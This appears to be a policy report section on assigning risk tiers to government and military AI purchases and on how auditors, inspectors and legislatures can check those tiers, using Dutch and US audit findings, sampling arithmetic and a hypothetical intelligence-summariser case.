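Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when a weapon changes substantially, but it doesn't define "substantially". A buyer can avoid that ambiguity by including numerical thresholds for a new review in the approval. For the ranking tool, the approving official might reconsider the tier if the share of unread applications rises by ten percentage points.

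Deciding the tier again after an update need not mean repeating the whole assessment. Vendors update some products every few weeks, and a full review each time would occupy the whole office. For most updates, a reviewer could rerun the fixed test cases, compare the current use with the decision statement, and record within an hour that the tier stands. The reviewer has to use the statement on which the tier was based, because a series of small changes can look harmless if each one is compared only with the last.

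### Purchase C over two years

Suppose a headquarters buys the summariser for a harmless purpose, and the tier on file stays at 1 for the whole contract. The last column gives the tier a reviewer should have chosen at each point.

| Month | What happens | Where it shows | Correct tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The headquarters buys the tool to summarise published background material for new staff | Approval file | 1 |
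| 4 | Analysts start using it for intelligence reports, but read every original before briefing anyone | Request for access to the classified network | 2 |
| 9 | The headquarters cuts its analysts from 12 to seven, and they brief the commander from the summaries | Staffing budget | 3 |
| 13 | The vendor replaces the model | Version number in the logs | 3, after new tests |
| 16 | An engineer feeds the summaries to the targeting tool (purchase D), which shows officers no original reports | Request for a data feed | 4 |
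| 20 | An update lets the summariser add places to the target list | New permission to edit the list | 4, with approval as a targeting tool |
| 24 | The contract comes up for renewal as a tool for "background reading" | Renewal file | 4 |

In month 4, the possible harm rises from a wasted hour to lost lives, but the analysts' reading keeps the tool's influence low. Under the strict interpretation of Military Standard 882E, the tool would already be in tier 3. Tier 3 is enough in month 9 only if the separate warning channel and the second headquarters are still in place.

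The staffing cut is easy to miss because the software doesn't change. If 240 reports arrive each day and each takes 15 minutes to read, 12 analysts need five hours each to read them all. Seven analysts need more than eight and a half hours each, before they write anything. They will probably stop reading some of the originals, even if the procedure requires it.

The data feed would turn the reading aid described in the statement from month 0 into evidence for air strikes. By month 16, it looks like a minor technical request because the commander has relied on the summaries for months. A reviewer who saw the request could block the feed and let the analysts keep the tool, with tier 3 checks. Officers could use the summaries for targeting once they could open the original reports and the testers had examined both tools together.

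The best time to intervene was month 4, when the headquarters could still have made network access conditional on better logs and test rights. By month 20 it needs tier 4 rights from a vendor that sold it a tier 1 licence, and the vendor has little reason to grant them before the renewal. If the contracting officer copies the old description into the new contract, the headquarters also loses the leverage that the renewal gave it.

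## Checking that tier decisions are right

An auditor who checks only that the paperwork is complete would pass the intelligence summariser (purchase C) at renewal, even though its file still describes it as a tool for background reading. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the tier with how people now use the system. It helps if that person gains nothing from a low tier.

### Who decides, and what they gain from a low tier

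| Who classifies | What they know best | What they gain from a low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its training data and its known faults | A cheaper product and a faster sale |
| Programme office | The decision, the workload and what busy staff really do | The tool arrives sooner, with less work |
| Central AI office | How other offices classified similar tools | A shorter review queue, and better adoption figures |
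| Outside body | The rules and past mistakes, but little about this workflow | Very little; it may prefer a high tier, because people will blame it for a missed danger |

The EU leaves the first decision about a system's tier to the vendor, and US civilian agencies leave it to one of their own officials. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that each public organisation is responsible for classifying its systems correctly. The government offers these organisations guides, webinars and a working group. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, argues in its *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that organisations have an incentive to choose "minimal risk" because it spares them the requirements, and that somebody needs to check them.

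A central AI office is further from the purchase, but it may not be neutral. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that the chief AI officers at Homeland Security and at Housing and Urban Development were also their departments' chief information officers. The person who could reverse a downgrade was therefore also responsible for delivering new technology. At the Transportation Department, a committee on safety, rights and security advises the chief AI officer, which at least brings in people with other priorities.

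No single party has both the knowledge and the independence, so it makes sense to divide the job. The programme office can write the decision statement, using technical facts from the vendor. The central office can then set the tier, and an outside body can check a sample of the tier decisions.

### Rules that make a low tier harder to claim

A presumption puts a purchase in the high tier unless the office justifies a lower one in writing, with reasons that should state facts a reviewer can check. Without the presumption, an office that writes nothing gets the low tier.

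Publishing downgrades lets outsiders compare an agency's reasons with its earlier statements, as reporters did with the family-separation tool. They can do this only if they can follow a tool from one year to the next. FedScoop reports that some US agencies don't keep the required identification numbers, which would link a tool's entries even if its name changed. Agencies can also publish less detail than they did before. Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who criticised the "principal basis" test, noticed that Veterans Affairs explained its protections for veterans less fully in 2025 than in 2024, though she accepted that the department might still be applying them.

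A register can also omit most AI systems. In 2024 the Dutch public register of algorithms contained only 22 of the 433 AI systems that government organisations reported to auditors, although many of the others didn't have to be registered. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament about whether to make registration a legal duty, reports that the register held 1,000 algorithms by September 2025. That total is little help in estimating how many AI systems are missing. Similarly, Canada requires departments to publish impact assessments, but a count of published assessments can't show how many departments failed to publish, so an auditor needs a second list, perhaps from contracts or software bills.

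A second signature should come from someone who doesn't work for the programme and whose career doesn't depend on its head. The US high-impact rules require comments from an independent reviewer once a use is in the higher class, but not when an official removes a use from that class. An agency could fix this by requiring the reviewer's signature on every downgrade.

Outside approval can be frequent and quick. The TIB, a Dutch committee that rules on whether the secret services may lawfully use intrusive powers such as hacking, handled 4,445 requests in 2024. The legal test for those requests is more settled than the test for most AI purchases, so a tier reviewer would probably work more slowly. But outside approval of a few hundred downgrades a year looks manageable.

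### How many low-tier entries to check

These rules miss any purchase that was placed directly in the lowest tier without anyone presuming it belonged in a higher one. To find such purchases, the auditor needs to check a random sample of low-tier entries. If 5% of those entries are misplaced, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them.

| Share misplaced | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample if the reviewer recognises only half the errors |
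|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The last column matters because a reviewer who reads only the file won't notice when a good description covers the wrong workflow. Half a day per entry, including a call to somebody who uses the tool, seems a reasonable minimum. At that rate, a sample of 60 takes 30 reviewer-days, or 5% of the time of an office with 600 reviewer-days. An office with only 54 low-tier purchases could check them all in 27 reviewer-days. The sample sizes assume a long list, and short lists need slightly fewer checks. For example, if 10 of 200 entries are misplaced, a sample of 51 is enough.

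Checking a sample of entries gives an estimate of how many are in the wrong tier, but leaves most of the errors uncorrected. The 2025 US inventory has 3,056 entries that agencies marked neither as high-impact nor as presumed high-impact but downgraded. If 5% of those were misplaced, about 153 would be wrong, and a sample of 60 would typically find three. The auditor would then know that the sorting needs work but not how much, because three errors in 60 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

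The auditor should also draw the sample from a list of payments to AI vendors and log-ins to their services, with duplicates removed, rather than from individual inventory entries. Those entries leave out purchases that nobody listed and the everyday commercial tools that US agencies report to OMB collectively.

### When checks deter

Checks can also deter offices from choosing too low a tier. An office that cares only about its own workload will choose the proper tier if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the work it would save by choosing the lower one.

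In the earlier example of the federal high-impact line, a downgrade saves an office 38 reviewer-days. If an office that gets caught only has to do the work it skipped, the check never deters, because the office loses nothing by trying. Suppose it also has to switch the tool off until that work is done, and that doing the tool's job by hand in the meantime takes 150 staff-days. Getting caught then means 188 days of work, so the check deters if the chance of detection is above 38/188, or about 20%.

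Sixty random checks among the 3,056 ordinary US entries would give each entry a 2% chance of selection, which is far too low. The same 60 checks among the 110 downgraded entries would give each a 55% chance. Even if reviewers recognised only half the errors, the chance of detection would be about 27%, which is still enough in this example. An auditor with limited time should check downgrades heavily. But some random checks of the lowest tier must continue, or offices will learn to avoid the presumption.

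Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, and heavy penalties could frighten offices into putting every purchase in the top tier. It seems fairer to penalise an office for leaving out or misstating facts than for making a judgement the reviewer disagrees with.

### What auditors have found

The broadest audit so far is *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), for which the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. All 70 answered. They reported 433 systems, of which 287 were in use or on trial, and they classified these under the EU AI Act themselves.

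| Organisations' own classification | Systems |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 |
| Limited risk | 60 |
| High risk | 30 |
| Unknown | 42 |

The organisations had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems. They had not assessed 81, and didn't know whether they had assessed the other 74. Even among the systems they rated high-risk, about a third had no assessment. Some organisations said this was because a trial was too early or the system used only public information.

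Three organisations classified their fingerprint-comparison systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The auditors noted that all three could be right if the organisations used the systems for different purposes. Another organisation admitted that it had provisionally rated simple AI as minimal-risk and advanced image and text processing as limited-risk. Those ratings were based on technology, and the organisation expected some to change when it classified the systems properly.

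The auditors didn't check the answers, and they left out military and national security systems. Their figures therefore show how organisations classify their own systems, but not how many classifications are wrong. Readers can also mistake what a figure covers. In questions published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, some senators wrote that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the public register, but the 5% referred to all 433 systems.

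The Dutch auditors look more closely at a few algorithms each year. According to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, they use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rate the remaining risk, which is always high if the controls are ineffective. The method is thorough, but the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament in February 2025 that the auditors would examine only three algorithms that year, as in previous years. At that rate, they would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in use in 2024.

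In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined whether agencies' inventories were accurate. Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal 2022. Only five gave complete information about every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development, and two had listed uses they later decided weren't AI. Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO still found gaps.

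GAO didn't test whether agencies had put uses in the right class, and the reporting rules have changed twice since then. But its findings still matter for any later audit, because an auditor can't draw a fair sample from an unreliable list.

### Whether agencies carried out the safeguards

A correct tier achieves little if nobody does the work it requires. AI Analytics counted what agencies reported about safeguards for the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 US inventory.

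| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Only 16 of 445 high-impact uses, or 4%, are recorded as allowing an appeal, but others with blank entries may allow one too. An agency could properly leave the fields empty for a system still in development. That can't explain all the blanks, since Brookings found gaps in most of the deployed uses too. Veterans Affairs, with almost half the entries, could also account for many of the blanks.

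It is fairer to count only the entries where the question about appeals applied and had an answer. Of the 128 entries with an answer, 34 were marked "not applicable", and 16 of the other 94 (17%) had an established process. Those 94 aren't a random sample, so the share could be higher or lower among entries with no answer. Agencies also compiled most of this information before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards.

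When an agency answers "established," an auditor should ask for proof. For an appeals process, the proof might be the last five completed appeals, with the dates, the results and the names of the officials who decided them. If there have been none, the auditor should find out whether the people affected knew they could appeal. An agency that answers "not applicable" should also give a reason. Some agencies answered that the law rules out an appeal, which a lawyer can check in an afternoon.

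Waivers are harder to trace. Of the 20 agency compliance plans FedScoop found in autumn 2025, 17 covered the procedure for waiving a safeguard, but no agency said it had granted a waiver, possibly because none had. An auditor can ask each chief AI officer for the list of waivers that the rules require and compare it with the safeguards missing from systems in use.

### The cost of a tier that is too high

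Most audits look for dangerous systems in low tiers, but putting less dangerous systems in the top tier also uses up reviewers' time. The office with 600 reviewer-days had 240 left for its 54 less dangerous purchases. If it wrongly put four of them in the top tier, at 60 days each, those four would take all 240 days and leave none for the other 50.

A few unnecessary reviews can also delay every useful tool behind them in the queue, because waiting times grow faster than the number of requests. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and one review at a time, the average time from request to decision is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). A team that can finish ten reviews a month takes half a month on average if it receives eight requests a month, one month if it receives nine, and two months if it receives nine and a half.

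There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of what over-classification costs public buyers. The closest figures are for the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the requirements in its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average €170,000 high-risk system, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. But a supporting study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large vendor can spread that cost over many sales, and a medical-device company may already have such a system. A small firm selling one ranking tool to one ministry would spend more on quality management than it earned from the sale, and might not bid. These forecasts were made before the law was final, so they are rough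 guides at best.

Evidence about delay is mostly anecdotal. One Dutch organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that its developers spend so much time accounting for their AI systems that it can be paralysing. The US Energy Department complained that its staff couldn't use the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for security authorisation, which is separate from tiering but also delays users.

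Some of those people will use a tool that nobody approved. A recruiter who pastes applications into a personal chatbot account is doing purchase B's work outside any tier, without logs, testing or a contract. The Dutch auditors excluded such personal use from their review, and an official inventory is unlikely to include it. An information security team can look for it by measuring traffic to outside AI services before and after the office delays or refuses a tool. A rise would suggest that the stricter tier has shifted some of the risk to tools the office does not oversee.

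A short first screening reduces these costs. Several Dutch organisations start with a quick scan and do a full assessment only if the scan gives them a reason to. Auditors should also include the top tier in their random sample, and check what the extra tests found and whether they changed the decision. If the top-tier tests for a type of tool keep finding nothing that the cheaper tests missed, that type may belong a tier lower.

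### Purchases the public can't see

An army can't publish its reasons for placing a targeting tool in a particular tier without telling an enemy something about how the tool works. Outsiders then can't compare descriptions, so checking the decision depends more on the few people with access.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can demand records and question staff. Those with security clearances can compare a classified tier file with what analysts do. The Small Business Administration's inspector general made this kind of comparison for an unclassified fraud model. But their independence has limits. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing certain sensitive operations and intelligence matters, although the inspector must then tell Congress. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

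Legislative committees can hold closed hearings, require regular reports and attach conditions to a programme's funding. The US defence committees already receive notice of waivers under the autonomous weapons directive, but the law on waivers doesn't cover a targeting tool that never needed a senior review. A committee could ask for the number of AI systems in each tier, every downgrade with its reasons, and the results of an inspector's random sample. The sample is probably the most useful of the three, because few committees have enough cleared technical staff to classify systems themselves.

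The Netherlands has done more of this checking in public than most countries. The CTIVD, an independent body that checks whether the two Dutch secret services act lawfully, investigated their use of AI and automated data analysis in 2025 and 2026. It reported in *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) that both services were adopting these tools faster than they were putting rules and safeguards in place, and that neither had central direction or a central overview of its systems. The CTIVD had raised a similar concern in 2020, about turning law and policy into daily practice, and concluded that the services still hadn't done enough. Ministers sent the report to parliament with their response, and the CTIVD will discuss with the services how they should report their progress.

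The missing overview is a serious obstacle because inspectors can't randomly sample systems that nobody has listed. Legislatures should therefore first demand a complete list of classified AI systems, even if only cleared inspectors may read it.

Some results can still be public. Suppose an inspector reports that she checked 60 of 400 low-tier systems and moved four to a higher tier. The public can then work out that about 27 of the 400 were probably misplaced, and that inspectors have yet to find most of them, without the report revealing anything about any particular system to an enemy.
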